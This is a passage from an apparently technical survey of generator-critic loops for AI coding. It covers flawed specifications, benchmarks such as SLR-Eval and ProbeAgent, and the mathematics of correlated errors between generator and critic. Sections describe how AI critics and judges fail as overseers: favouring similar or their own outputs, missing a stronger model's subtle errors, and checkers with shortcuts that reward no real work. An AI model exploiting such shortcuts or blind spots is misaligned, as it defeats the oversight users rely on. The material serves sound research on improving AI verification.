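Most of the critics described so far worked from a requirement that the researchers assumed was correct. If the requirement is wrong, a critic that accurately checks work against it will approve work the user doesn't want.

Suppose two car park operators give a loop the same one-line tariff. One wants a flat overnight fee and the other doesn't, but neither has written this down. The generator returns the same function to both, so it is right for one operator and wrong for the other. The critic reads the same tariff and function each time, so it has no grounds for different verdicts. To catch the error, it needs information that is in neither text, such as what the operator is trying to achieve, how the existing ticket machines treat overnight stays, or what the operator says when asked.

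### Reviewing designs before anyone writes the code

Large open-source projects routinely review specifications. A contributor publishes a design proposal, often called a request for comments, and the maintainers discuss it until they accept a revised version or reject it. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 58 of these proposals to test whether agents could find the faults that the maintainers had found. The proposals came from Linux, Kubernetes, Rust, Python, React, vLLM and TVM.

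Few other benchmarks test this. Hamblin and colleagues looked at 26 public coding benchmarks that AI companies had reported with new models over the previous year, and 24 of them fixed the required behaviour in advance.

Each agent received the original proposal, the project's code and, for most projects, its earlier proposals, all as they stood on the day of submission. The agent had to list the proposal's deficiencies and suggest a concrete revision for each. Three language models extracted the answer key from the maintainers' discussions, and researchers then checked every entry, changing or removing about a quarter. The final key had 1,726 criteria, of which 904 described deficiencies and 822 described revisions.

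A criterion earned 1 if the agent's list satisfied it, −1 if the list contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Nine verdicts from three judge models decided which. The criteria sat in groups by topic, each with a weight w from 1 to 3 for its importance, and a group's score was the weighted average of the scores s inside it:

```
group score = (w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wn sn) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wn)
```

One group had four criteria with weights 2, 2, 2 and 3. An agent that satisfied the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 2 scored 5/9, or 0.56. Groups combined into larger groups in the same way, and a total of 1 meant full agreement with the maintainers.

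Hamblin and colleagues tested 23 agents, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate agent. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored highest, at 0.447, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.420. All 23 agents failed the same 35.6 percent of the criteria.

These scores measure agreement with the maintainers, which is narrower than the quality of a review. A valid criticism earned nothing if no maintainer had raised it. An agent could also lose points for a defensible design that the maintainers had rejected, and contradicting the maintainers in this way lowered Grok 4.6's score at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223. A perfect score represents the pooled judgment of about 15 reviewers per proposal, so one maintainer working alone would presumably fall well short of it too. The judges were also a little stricter than two human graders, agreeing with them on about nine criteria in ten and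 usually withholding credit on the rest.

The proposals date from 2014 to 2025 and the discussions are public, so some models may have been trained on the answers, which could have raised the scores.

### Gang scheduling in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of computers. It divides each application into units called pods, and its scheduler normally finds a place for one pod at a time. This can go wrong with a job such as distributed AI training, which makes progress only when all its pods are running. Suppose two jobs need four graphics processors each and the cluster has only four. If the scheduler gives two to each job, each will wait for processors that the other is holding. Gang scheduling avoids this deadlock by placing all the pods in a group or none.

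A 2025 proposal to add gang scheduling to Kubernetes contained an unclear clause, an ineffective one and an inconsistent one.

The unclear clause let an application divide its pods into several groups, each scheduled as its own gang, but did not specify whether one group could start if another could not be scheduled. A careful reader could notice this ambiguity but could not resolve it from the text.

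Under the ineffective clause, the scheduler would still place pods one by one, holding the resources for each until the whole group was placed. Two groups could then take two processors each and block each other, even though avoiding this deadlock was one of the proposal's stated goals. To find the fault, a reviewer had to keep that goal in mind and work out what the mechanism would do with two competing groups.

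The inconsistent clause let each application set its own timeout, after which the scheduler would release the resources of a group that was still incomplete. An application with a long timeout could keep scarce processors from other applications. This conflicts with the Kubernetes convention that administrators decide how applications share a cluster, and a reviewer would need to know that convention to see the conflict.

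A critic that saw only the proposal could have approved code that followed all three clauses. A lot of code depended on those clauses, since within a year the project had merged at least 23 changes for gang scheduling, totalling about 32,800 lines.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.525 on this proposal, with 32 suggestions. The table compares its response to the three clauses with what the maintainers decided.

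| Clause | Maintainers' decision | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups in one application | Groups run independently, and pods that need each other must share a group | Did not raise the question |
| Pods placed one at a time | Keep this for the first release, then place whole groups together in the next | Found the deadlock, but left whole-group placement to an unspecified later release |
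| Timeout set by the application | Remove it, and put any timeout in the scheduler's own settings | Proposed removing it because its start and expiry were undefined, and missed that one job could block others |

### Omissions that no clause reveals

Omissions made up 58.0 percent of the deficiencies in SLR-Eval, but agents found only 22.8 percent of them on average. They found a larger share of the other three classes, which were ambiguity, inconsistency and ineffectiveness. The high share of omissions is consistent with a 2017 survey, cited by Hamblin and colleagues, in which 109 of 228 companies ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among their five most important problems with requirements.

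Critics catch nearly all short programs that fail a written requirement because they can check the program against the specification clause by clause. A critic can find the parking function's missing daily maximum this way. But no clause mentions the overnight fee, so the critic has to think of overnight stays unprompted. The omissions in SLR-Eval were also gaps in the specification, which explains the low detection rate. Cuadron and Gupta's results for whole projects fit this explanation, since the most common cause of failure there was damage to behaviour that the request didn't cover.

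It is difficult to say how much harder unstated omissions are to detect. Farrag's critics read functions of a few lines, while the agents in SLR-Eval reviewed designs for entire systems, so their detection rates are not comparable. Comparing fault classes within SLR-Eval is fairer because the agents and proposals were the same, but the scoring may have lowered the detection rate for omissions more than for other faults. A proposal leaves out many things, and an agent can easily name a real gap that the maintainers never discussed. This mismatch is less likely with an inconsistent clause, because the agent and the maintainers are looking at the same sentence.

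Agents did worst on questions of scope, rationale and high-level design, where they satisfied 11.1 percent of the criteria on average. They used 36 to 65 percent of their tool calls to read code and only 6 to 16 percent to read past proposals and discussions, where projects often record their reasons and rejected alternatives. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that agents would do better if they spent more time on this history.

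Agents often found a deficiency but didn't repair it correctly. For the deficiencies they correctly identified, they satisfied only 47 percent of the matching revision criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort satisfied 60 percent. By contrast, most of the fixes that Farrag's critics proposed for faulty programs worked. Someone repairing a specification has to decide what the software should do, which a programmer repairing a function already knows, and the maintainers had often chosen one of several workable answers. In a loop, a critic might correctly report that a timeout is undefined, and the generator might then supply a definition that the user would not have accepted.

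### Checkers with the instruction beside them

A critic can also review a checker, the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded, alongside the instruction it is meant to enforce. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds test tasks to discover where agents fail. Each task consists of an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a checker. The checker is an executable specification, and a fault in it would lead to wrong results for the agents under test.

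Every candidate task first went through an execution check, in which the reference solution had to pass and an agent that did nothing had to fail. A model that could read the files but not run them then reviewed whether the checker rewarded the work described in the instruction. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the execution check rejected 349 candidates, and the review rejected 638 of those remaining, or 58 percent.

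The reviewer's most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would pass the checker without the intended work. Running the reference solution or an agent that does nothing couldn't expose these shortcuts, because neither takes them. In 323 rounds the checker failed to test the requested outcome, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that the instruction didn't contain. Some rounds had several findings.

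Faults like these are easier to see because the reviewer has two texts to compare. If an instruction calls for a report with the correct total and the checker tests only that a file exists, anyone who reads both will notice the mismatch, which would not be apparent from the checker alone. The comparison can also expose gaps in the instruction. In 220 rounds the reviewer found that the instruction lacked a rule needed to solve the task, probably because the checker or the reference solution relied on that rule. A second written record of the intent can therefore reveal an omission. The agents in SLR-Eval had no such record in one place, because the maintainers' intentions were scattered through code and years of discussion, or not written down at all.

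The number of faulty tasks was somewhat lower than the 638 rejections, because some rejections may have been false and one task could be rejected several times if the builder resubmitted a repaired candidate. The review also missed faults. When Huang, Ma and colleagues audited 20 of the finished environments by hand, they found six with a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. Some checkers, for example, required exact spacing that wasn't specified in the instruction.

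### Loops that refine the requirements

A team can also run a generator-critic loop on the specification before any code exists. *Agent4RE* (Tang, Li and Runkler, 2026) starts from a short project description. An interviewer agent questions a stakeholder agent that plays the customer, and a generator turns the answers into a requirements document. A critic then reviews the document for ambiguity, completeness and consistency, and the generator revises it. In another version, software engineers also add brief comments.

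Tang and colleagues compared the results with 50 requirements documents that people had written for real projects. Three developers rated the generated documents from 1 to 4. With GPT-5, the average rating was 2.92 without revision, 3.12 after a round of self-criticism, and 3.29 when the engineers commented as well.

The stakeholder agent answers from a project summary and the model's general knowledge, so it can describe what customers usually want but not what a particular customer wants. For the car park, it might well mention overnight stays, but it would have to invent the fee. The engineers who commented had the original documents, so they were in the position of a user who knows the answer. Their contribution to the ratings is probably the better guide to what a real user could add, though they kept their comments short.

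Self-criticism may also have changed the product that the documents described. Similarity in meaning to the original documents, measured with Sentence-BERT, fell from 0.370 to 0.319 for GPT-5 and from 0.414 to 0.307 for GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the models altering content as they revised. The developers still preferred the revised documents, so some of the drop may reflect wording. But a document can become clearer and more complete while becoming less faithful to what the customer meant, and a critic that checks only for clarity and completeness would approve of the change.

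*REPROMPT* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar group of agents to turn a user's short prompt into a detailed one, but the user must confirm the result of each stage before the next begins. Human assessors rated their overall satisfaction with the resulting applications at 6.3 out of 7 for games and 6.5 for tools. Confirmation lets the user remove a requirement the agents invented. It probably helps less with a missing requirement, because the user has to notice that it isn't there.

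### Asking the user

The instruction "Output the square of A + B" can mean (A + B)² or A² + B. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that a model that can't ask which is meant has to choose one reading and write the program for that. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that detected ambiguous programming requests and asked questions before writing code. Later benchmarks measure whether models ask at the right time and how much the answers help.

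Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took 500 problem reports from real software projects and had a language model remove the details. Agents then tried to fix each problem using the full report, the shortened report, or the shortened report plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. When the prompt required agents to question the user, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate with shortened reports was 89 percent of its rate with full reports. For Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, the figure was 54 percent.

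Without such a prompt, the agents almost never asked. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full or the shortened version of a report and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44 percent of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed the importance of asking, this fell to 18 percent, and the model asked needless questions about only 3 percent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. The shortened reports had lost most of their detail, so a single missing rule would probably be harder to notice.

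*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller gaps. The researchers deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and let models ask one question at a time. The problems required about 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. GPT-5 solved 41.1 percent of the incomplete problems and 52.5 percent of the complete ones. When a problem had two missing details, no model asked about both more than 8 percent of the time. Models were better at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places than a missing rule for comparing items or breaking ties.

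Some of these gaps may have been resolvable without asking a question. Fang and colleagues describe one failure in which they had deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards was never empty. The model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, although the remaining text described a stack of 100 cards. In another failure, they had deleted an example of a shortest palindrome, and the model produced one that was too long, although the word "shortest" was still in the text. A critic could have caught both mistakes by comparing the program with the remaining text.

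Both benchmarks tested models that are now at least a generation old. Neither included a separate critic, so the results show how generators behave when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask.

Many questions don't need to go to the user. In Ambig-SWE, agents sometimes asked which files to change, though they could have found this in the code. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there, which was often the behaviour the user expected. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained similar amounts of information.

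When a specification allows more than one result, the difference matters, and neither the purpose, the existing system nor any written record favours one, the only way to settle the point is to ask the user. In the gang-scheduling proposal, a reviewer could show the deadlock by reasoning and object to the timeout by citing the project's conventions, but the maintainers had to decide whether groups should run independently. Similarly, a sign at the car park entrance might show when the first paid hour begins, but if nobody has written down the overnight fee, only the operator can supply it. Requests for engineering simulations, which a later section covers, can leave out physical details in the same way.

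A basic generator-critic loop has no way to ask the user about an ambiguity in the specification. The critic can only approve the work or send comments to the generator. If it reports an ambiguity, the generator will pick an interpretation. The critic may then approve the new draft because it fits the specification, and the user never learns that there was a choice. To prevent this, the critic needs a third option that pauses the loop and sends the question to the user.

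## When generator and critic make the same mistake

Even a critic with a clear specification can be a poor check on a particular generator. If the critic tends to make mistakes on the same drafts as the generator, it will approve many drafts it should reject, even if it judges most other drafts correctly.

Two agents' errors are independent when knowing that one agent is wrong gives no information about whether the other is. Let e_g be the share of drafts that are wrong, and e_c the share of the critic's verdicts that are wrong, counting both false acceptances and false rejections. With independent errors, both agents are wrong on a share e_g × e_c of the drafts. In general the share is

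```
P(both wrong) = e_g e_c + ρ √( e_g (1 − e_g) e_c (1 − e_c) )
```

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two errors, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If an error counts as 1 and a correct result as 0, the covariance of the two agents' errors is P(both wrong) − e_g e_c. Dividing this by the product of the errors' standard deviations, the square root above, gives ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to two models that judge the same claims.

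Suppose the generator gets 20 percent of its drafts wrong and the critic gets 10 percent of its verdicts wrong. If the errors are independent, both agents are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, of the drafts. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors adds 0.25 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3 percentage points, for a total of 5 percent. The critic's overall error rate is 10 percent in both cases, but with the correlation it accepts a quarter of the wrong drafts instead of a tenth, and rejects about 6 percent of the correct ones instead of 10. An error rate measured on another generator's drafts would not reveal this correlation. In the worst case, every wrong verdict falls on a wrong draft, and both agents are wrong on 10 percent of the drafts.

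Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

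Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers work separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half the drafts in the example are for easy tasks, on which neither agent makes mistakes. On the hard half, the generator is wrong 40 percent of the time and the critic 20 percent, so their overall error rates are still 20 and 10 percent. Even if their errors are independent within the hard half, both agents are wrong on 8 percent of it. That is 4 percent of all drafts, twice the 2 percent expected if their errors were independent across all drafts.

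Language-model agents can also make the same mistake because their models share weaknesses, because the generator's errors are too subtle for the critic to detect, or because both agents misread the specification in the same way.

### Models with the same weaknesses

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the public test results of hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, used the same architecture or were similar in size. In one extreme case, two Llama models did so 97 percent of the time, presumably because one extended the other's technology to images. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

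This similarity affects how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured how alike two models were by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions and subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Accuracy explained part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the link remained for every judge after they controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice questions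 and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

To measure how much correlation adds to shared error, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models give yes-or-no judgments on true and false claims from five public datasets. On average, two models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. The correlation was 0.25, as in the worked example, and accounted for 4.0 of the 13.3 points. The other 9.3 points are what independent models with the same error rates would produce, so most of the shared error came from the models' individual inaccuracy. The models answered without reasoning first, and current critics that reason at length would probably have lower error rates.

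A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it wrote that answer itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images. Each model then checked wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation that did not reveal which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted wrong answers and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced it. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

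The models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers, doing so far more often than the critics of short programs in earlier sections did. One reason is that checking an answer about an image usually means examining the image and answering the question again, so the critic's task is no easier than the generator's. When the models used these verdicts as feedback for five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved, and at most 6 percent were corrected.

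### Errors too subtle for the critic

A critic may also miss errors because the generator is too capable for it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had six sizes of Qwen2.5 solve school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o mini judge every solution without seeing the answer key. GPT-4o mini accepted 12 percent of the wrong solutions from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55 percent of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rates for the three largest models were too close to tell apart.

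Rajput and colleagues conclude that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for any fixed critic to catch. A stronger model also solves the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on harder ones, where the critic is more likely to be wrong too. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. Neither requires the generator and critic to be from the same model family, and in this experiment they came from different developers.

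A stronger generator makes fewer errors, so the total number that get past the critic may still fall. At the rates above, the 14-billion-parameter model would let fewer errors through than the smallest model only if it made less than 22 percent as many errors.

Stronger critics accept fewer wrong solutions. On harder mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 percent of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5 and 9 percent. These acceptance rates are based on fewer than 80 wrong solutions. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46 percent of all solutions when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly one correct solution in six.

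The capability gap may help explain why critics did little better than guessing on whole software projects in Cuadron and Gupta's study. Strong models had written the faulty code, so the remaining mistakes were probably hard to see.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

If the generator and the critic misread the car park tariff in the same way, tests that either of them writes won't expose the mistake. The tests will probably include 4 pounds as the expected charge for 75 minutes, which is what the faulty function charges.

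*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. Each model wrote programs for tasks from three public benchmarks, and the researchers kept one faulty program per task, favouring faults that few of the benchmark's own tests exposed. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

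Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14 percent of the faults, and those written from the description alone detected 25 percent. The difference ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models and was statistically significant for each.

Even in a new conversation, adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Giving the models only the code lowered it by another 1.9 points, so they seem to have relied mostly on the code when they had it. Prompting them to reason step by step or check the finished tests did not close the gap. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained it. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected outputs caused the gap. Tests written with the code in view often triggered the faulty behaviour but apparently required the wrong result.

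A model can also misread a specification the same way in separate attempts when it sees no code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote three sets of tests for a function that names spreadsheet columns. All three required the function to raise an error for column 0. The specification described the input only as a positive integer, and the reference program returned an empty string for zero. Anyone who treated the agreement between the three sets as confirmation would have rejected a correct program.

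### The same model in a fresh context

Many loops use one model in both roles but give the critic a fresh context, a new conversation in which the draft is presented as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the effect of this change of role by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. The model left the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 uncorrected in its own reply, but answered that the sum was 2 when the claim was in the user's message.

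Tsui defined the blind spot as the share of correction ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent, meaning that the models recovered from errors in their own replies only about a third as often as from the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which shows that the models were able to do better. Tsui traced the problem to training data that contained almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

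Tsui had to plant the errors to make the comparison fair, but a model can often recognise a planted error because it would not have made it itself. When the models had really made the mistakes and left them uncorrected, presenting the mistakes as somebody else's led to a correct answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. A critic that only has to reject the draft, without finding the right answer, might do somewhat better.

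A fresh context therefore helps with errors the model could recognise but would let pass in its own reply. It helps much less with errors that come from the model's beliefs or its reading of the specification, because the critic is the same model. The medical-image experiment supports this: every checker had a fresh context and still favoured its own errors. Current reasoning models probably gain less from the change of role than the models of 2025 did.

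### A critic from another family

Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the critic from a different developer, as is usually advised, hardly changed the number of errors the two models shared, although it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in a same-family pair accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgments, the rates were 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. These results come from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, and may not carry over exactly to written verdicts.

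The formula shows why a lower correlation can make so little difference. The table applies the two correlations to a generator that gets 20 percent of its drafts wrong. The critics' error rates are invented.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 6.7% |
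| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 4.1% |

Using a critic from a different model family removes about a fifth of the shared errors if the new critic is as accurate as the old one, but a less accurate critic can cancel the benefit. Halving the critic's error rate helps more than changing families, even though the correlation between the generator's and critic's errors stays the same.

Using a different model as the critic may help more when the alternative is the same model in both roles. Gorbett and colleagues compared only pairs of different models, whereas the strong preference for a model's own errors reported in *Verification Mirage* appeared when one model checked itself. A second model from the same family might remove part of that preference, but neither study tested this directly.

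Model family is also a poor guide to how a particular pair will behave. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs and datasets. A designer would learn more by having a sample of drafts checked independently and counting how many of the wrong ones the chosen critic accepts. Adding critics has limits too, as Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

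Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about both a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 percent. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The designer of a loop could ask the critic, in separate conversations, whether a draft satisfies a clause and whether the draft violates it, but the same limit would apply.

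### Withholding the generator's reasoning

A critic that reads the generator's explanation may adopt its assumptions. This happened with the Selenium change described earlier, where every model approved code that contradicted the accompanying description. Withholding the explanation should make the critic's judgment more independent, but none of the studies here compares the same critic with and without the explanation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

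*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system built on a similar principle. One agent drafts a document, another checks its facts against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 writing tasks, the fact-checker classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. Because all the agents used the same family of models and there was no comparison group in which every agent saw everything, the results can't show whether the separation helped. The system withheld source documents, which is different from withholding the generator's reasoning.

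Jin and colleagues went further and hid the answer itself. For each wrong answer, the model solved the problem again without seeing its earlier attempt. In 79.0 percent of cases it gave the same answer or a compatible one, so the weakness that produced the error remained even without the first answer's influence.

Asking a narrower question worked better. When the new answer differed from the old one, the model reduced the disagreement to a single visible detail, such as which side of the image a feature was on. It then checked the image for that detail in a fresh conversation that mentioned neither answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This overturned 23.9 percent of the false acceptances and 12.1 percent of the correct acceptances. A fuller version of the method lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that hid the answer.

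Withholding the reasoning also makes the generator's assumptions harder to find. If the generator writes "I treat the free half hour as part of the first paid hour", an attentive critic can object that the tariff doesn't specify this. Without that note, the critic has to discover the assumption in the code. A designer could have the generator list its assumptions separately, then give the critic the list without the supporting arguments.

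### Writing tests before the code

Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the task description in a new conversation detected almost twice as many faults as tests written with the code visible. Tests written without seeing the code can't copy its mistakes. The advantage remained when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. Even the tests written from the description missed about three-quarters of the faults, which the researchers had selected to be hard to find.

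Haeri and Ghelichi report a much larger effect when the test writer has a fuller specification. A model first wrote small programs from short requests that left out some of the rules. A second model then wrote tests from either the same request, plus an instruction to cover edge cases, or a full list of the rules. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 first drafts were faulty. Tests from the short request caught 18 of them, and tests from the full list caught all 30. After one round of repair, 60 percent of the programs were correct when the tests came from the short request, and 100 percent when they came from the full list.

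Most of the difference came from the rules themselves. The test writer's tests caught 27 of the 30 faulty drafts when it received the rules as an ordinary paragraph, but only two when it had just the short request and planned its own list of cases. On three trickier tasks, tests written from the short request wrongly rejected correct programs in 33 percent of checks, while tests written from the rules never did.

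But the model that wrote the programs never saw those rules, so the experiment measures the value of information the generator lacked more than the value of writing tests early. The rule list was a second record of the intent, like the checkers in the previous section that exposed gaps in instructions. When the request fully specified an algorithm, the models made no errors in 45 drafts, so the tests had nothing to catch. Without the list's validation rules, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty drafts. A list that a model derived from the short request alone recovered only part of the benefit, because it mostly repeated the request.

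Even a complete specification does not guarantee thorough tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) contains detailed specifications of 165 applications and, for each, an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement. Agents wrote test suites from the specifications without seeing any code. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, detected 55.5 percent of the faulty versions, and GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1 percent. The other four models each detected less than 40 percent.

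The agents generally understood what the applications should do. When run on the correct application, 96.1 percent of Claude Opus 5's tests passed, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests. The agents' test suites mainly lacked the right combinations of inputs to expose the faults. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a faulty version ignored the second, which a test with only one path could not reveal. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, so the results may understate how well such tests catch broader mistakes.

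Weaker models also write many tests that are wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35 to 51 percent of the tests from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model were valid on one set of difficult programming tasks. The paper's method generates each test several times and keeps the most common version. It then runs the tests on several candidate programs, selects the program with the strongest agreement, and discards the tests that program fails. This raised the share of valid tests by up to 39 percent.

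Voting removes random mistakes, but it would keep a mistake that most of the attempts share. The three sets of tests that rejected column 0 would have agreed with one another. If most of the candidate programs also raised an error for zero, the method would keep the wrong test and might select a wrong program.

### A stronger generator or a specialised critic

A team can also try to reduce shared errors by improving the generator, so that fewer mistakes reach the critic. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared this with changing the critic. They paired two generators, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with three critics: the code specialist Codestral, the reasoning specialist DeepSeek-R1 and the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair had a first attempt and up to three revisions for each of 367 competitive programming problems.

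On the 200 Codeforces problems, pairs with GPT-5 as the generator solved 38.7 percent on average and pairs with GPT-4 solved 23.5 percent, a highly significant difference of 15.2 points. With the same generator, changing the critic changed the result by only 2 to 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the best results as critic with both generators, but none of the differences between critics was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A sample of 200 problems could easily miss a real difference that small.

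In this experiment, Codeforces decided whether each program was correct by running it on hidden tests. The critic received the verdict and any details the site disclosed about the failure, and only had to explain the failure and suggest a repair, so it could not end the loop by accepting a wrong program. The results therefore support spending on a better generator when a reliable outside test decides which programs to accept. If the critic decides, Rajput and colleagues' findings suggest that a stronger generator may also need a stronger critic, because a larger share of its remaining errors will look correct.

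## What approval shows and when the loop should stop

The probability that approved work is right depends on both the critic's error rates and the share of the generator's drafts that were right before the check, so a user can't estimate it from the error rates alone.

Let q be the share of drafts that are right, r the critic's false rejection rate and a its false acceptance rate. Out of all drafts, the critic approves a share q(1 − r) that are right and a share (1 − q)a that are wrong. The chance that an approved draft is right, known as the critic's precision, is therefore

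```
P(right | approved) = q(1 − r) / [ q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a ]
```

A critic's approval multiplies the odds that a draft is right by (1 − r)/a, where r is the share of right drafts it rejects and a is the share of wrong drafts it accepts. If a critic accepts right and wrong drafts equally often, this factor is one and its approval carries no information. Several of the critics that Cuadron and Gupta tested on whole projects had factors close to one. If 60 percent of the drafts were right to begin with, approval by one of the seven most lenient critics would raise the chance that a draft is right to 64 percent at most.

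### One hundred drafts

Suppose a generator writes one draft for each of 100 tasks. Sixty of the drafts are right, and the critic rejects 6 percent of them. Another 30 contain an error that the critic can detect, and it accepts such drafts 1 percent of the time. The remaining 10 contain an error that it can't detect, for example because the specification omits a rule or both agents misread a clause, and it always accepts these. The 1 and 6 percent rates are close to what Farrag measured on short programs, while the other numbers are invented.

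| Drafts | Number | Approved at first check | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 56.4 | 3.6 |
| Error the critic can see | 30 | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Error the critic can't see | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

An approved draft is right with probability 56.4/66.7, or 84.6 percent. Here a is the average approval rate over all 40 wrong drafts, 10.3/40, or about 26 percent. If a had been measured on a benchmark that contained only visible errors, it would have been 1 percent, and the formula would have given 99.3 percent. A user relying on that figure would expect one wrong draft in about 140 approvals, when in fact more than one in seven would be wrong.

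If the critic caught every visible error, the chance that an approved draft is right would rise only from 84.6 to 84.9 percent. If it instead stopped rejecting right drafts, the chance would rise to 85.3 percent. Making half of the invisible errors visible, for instance by adding the missing rules to the specification, would raise it to 91.3 percent.

### Redrafting until the critic approves

Now suppose the generator throws away each rejected draft and starts again, and that every new draft is a fresh draw from the same mix of right and wrong work. Each round then approves the same share s of the drafts it receives, where s = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a, or 66.7 percent here. After n rounds,

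```
share approved            = 1 − (1 − s)^n
share approved and right  = [ q(1 − r) / s ] × [ 1 − (1 − s)^n ]
```

The first factor in the second line is the precision. It doesn't contain n, so more rounds don't change the chance that an approval is right, though they raise the share of tasks that end in approval. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result in different notation, along with versions for several generators and for critics that give scores.

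| Round limit | Approved | Approved and right | Approved and wrong | Right among approved |
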